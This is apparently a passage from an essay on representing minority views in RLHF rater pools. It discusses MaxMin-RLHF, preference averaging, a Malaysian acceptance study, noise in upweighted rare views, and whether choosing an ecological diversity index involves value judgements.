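Quotas can go further by guaranteeing a small group more places than its share of the population would give it. Steel and colleagues discuss such quotas for deliberative mini-publics, in which members of the public learn about an issue and advise policymakers. An Australian panel might include a higher proportion of Aboriginal people than there is in the population, because a proportional panel of 20 could easily include none, or only one, who would have to speak for the whole group.

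Other methods change the training objective. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes one called MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose one response has a reward of 0.9 for 80% of users and 0.2 for the other 20%, while a second response has rewards of 0.7 and 0.9 for the same groups. The average reward is slightly higher for the first response, at 0.76 compared with 0.74. But the lowest group reward is 0.2 for the first response and 0.7 for the second, so MaxMin-RLHF favours the second.

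Supporters of such methods point out that averaging is not neutral, because training one reward model on pooled labels already applies an unstated rule for combining people's preferences (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes that this rule systematically disadvantages minority groups. Its experiments used controlled data and fixed groups and changed only the reward model, so they show how the problem can arise but not how large it is in commercial systems.

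MaxMin-RLHF has to compare rewards between groups, but the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on reward differences within a group. Adding five to all of one group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group appears worst off. The method also works badly when the worst-off group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* reports that a minority needed to make up about 20% of the data before its results approached parity with the majority's. Protecting a group that makes up 2% of the data would therefore require oversampling it first or using a method that learns more from fewer people.

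Some of the answers that developers discard are common. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses, judged by three people who could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. For example, people asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably give 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

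That percentage is weak evidence of cultural differences, though. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that some discarded answers reflected different ways of understanding the question.

### Noise, harmful views and equal votes

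Giving extra weight to rare views can amplify mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters sincerely object to a response and another 30 object by accident. Counting every objection ten times would raise the objectors' share from 5% to 34%, and three-fifths of that share would come from mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite evidence in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets, but errors are likely to make up a larger fraction of the votes for a very rare view.

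A developer can reduce this problem by giving extra weight to groups chosen in advance, not to whichever labels turn out to be rare. Those groups' mistakes would still count for more, but so would their other labels, and the developer would not be selecting for mistakes. Before acting on a rare objection, the developer can also ask the rater the same question again or ask for a reason.

A harder objection is that some rare views are harmful. Steel and colleagues quote the philosopher Sandra Harding, who wanted science to include people previously excluded from decisions that affect them. Harding contrasted this with "mere diversity", which would also require including oppressive views such as white supremacism. Richness has this problem because it rises by one for any new view, harmful or not. Conservationists face a similar difficulty because, as Sarkar notes, the species they might count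 include those that cause or carry disease.

Recording a view does not oblige anyone to follow it, however. A consultation can list every view, reject some and publish the reasons. Giving a view extra weight needs a better justification than its rarity, such as evidence that a response particularly affects the people who object to it. Someone must still decide which views are harmful, and that person may dismiss a legitimate objection. Chua and colleagues make the related point that a low score cannot distinguish a wrong answer from one that is valid from a viewpoint few raters share.

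The objection that votes should be equal is strongest when raters have authority. If a group with 5% of the population gets 20% of the weight, each of its members counts 4.75 times as much as anyone outside it. Coyne treats majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements, especially when people who lose on one question may win on others. But a small group may lose every time, which makes the usual defence of majority rule much weaker.

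Developers also have options that legislatures lack. A chatbot can often give different people different answers, so developers don't always have to pick a single winner. When they do need one decision, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue binding majority rulings but publish the dissenting opinions.

Oversampling a small group is easier to justify than giving it extra votes, because oversampling helps a developer learn more about the group without reducing anyone else's say. Extra votes are easiest to defend when a group has much more at stake than others or would otherwise always lose.

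### Is choosing an index a value judgement?

In *From metrics to meaning*, Newman and Peres-Neto imagine a biologist who must recommend which of two sites to open to development. One site has more species, and the other has a more even mix. Their diversity profiles cross, so which site ranks as more diverse depends on the order of the index. Newman and Peres-Neto argue that science cannot determine the right order, because choosing one means deciding which aspect of diversity matters most. They compare diversity to fairness and democratic representation, which they think reasonable people will always understand differently.

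This is right when nobody has specified a purpose. Deciding to estimate an average is a value judgement, but once a developer has made it, the variance formula requires order 2, whatever else the developer values.

In Simpson's measure, a species with share p contributes p² to a sum that measures concentration, so a large contribution means less diversity. The measure therefore doesn't favour dominant species, although Newman and Peres-Neto also suggest that it does because those species contribute most to the sum. For example, a developer trying to raise PRISM's order 2 figure would recruit fewer Americans.

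Sarkar lists six conditions that ecologists have proposed for a measure of diversity and concludes that no single measure can meet them all. Two of them, richness and evenness, can easily conflict, as they did for PRISM's countries of birth and residence. Sarkar adds that after half a century it was still unclear what most measures other than richness were good for. That criticism is weaker for rater pools, where diversity of order 2 has a clear use.

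Values also affect what gets counted. Sarkar points out that the US Endangered Species Act protects species, while the Nature Conservancy, a charity, prioritizes types of habitat. Scientific evidence can inform that choice but cannot settle it, although people can still argue for one option over another. Sarkar later describes biodiversity as "a fundamentally normative concept" in *Biodiversity and Systematic Conservation Planning for the Twenty-first Century*.

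For rater pools, how raters are grouped into types can matter more than the order of the index. Moving from order 1 to order 2 roughly halved PRISM's effective number of birth countries, but merging six mostly English-speaking countries, including Ireland and the United States, into one type cut the order 2 figure by two-thirds. Whether Irish and American raters should count as the same type depends on which differences between them the developer thinks are important.
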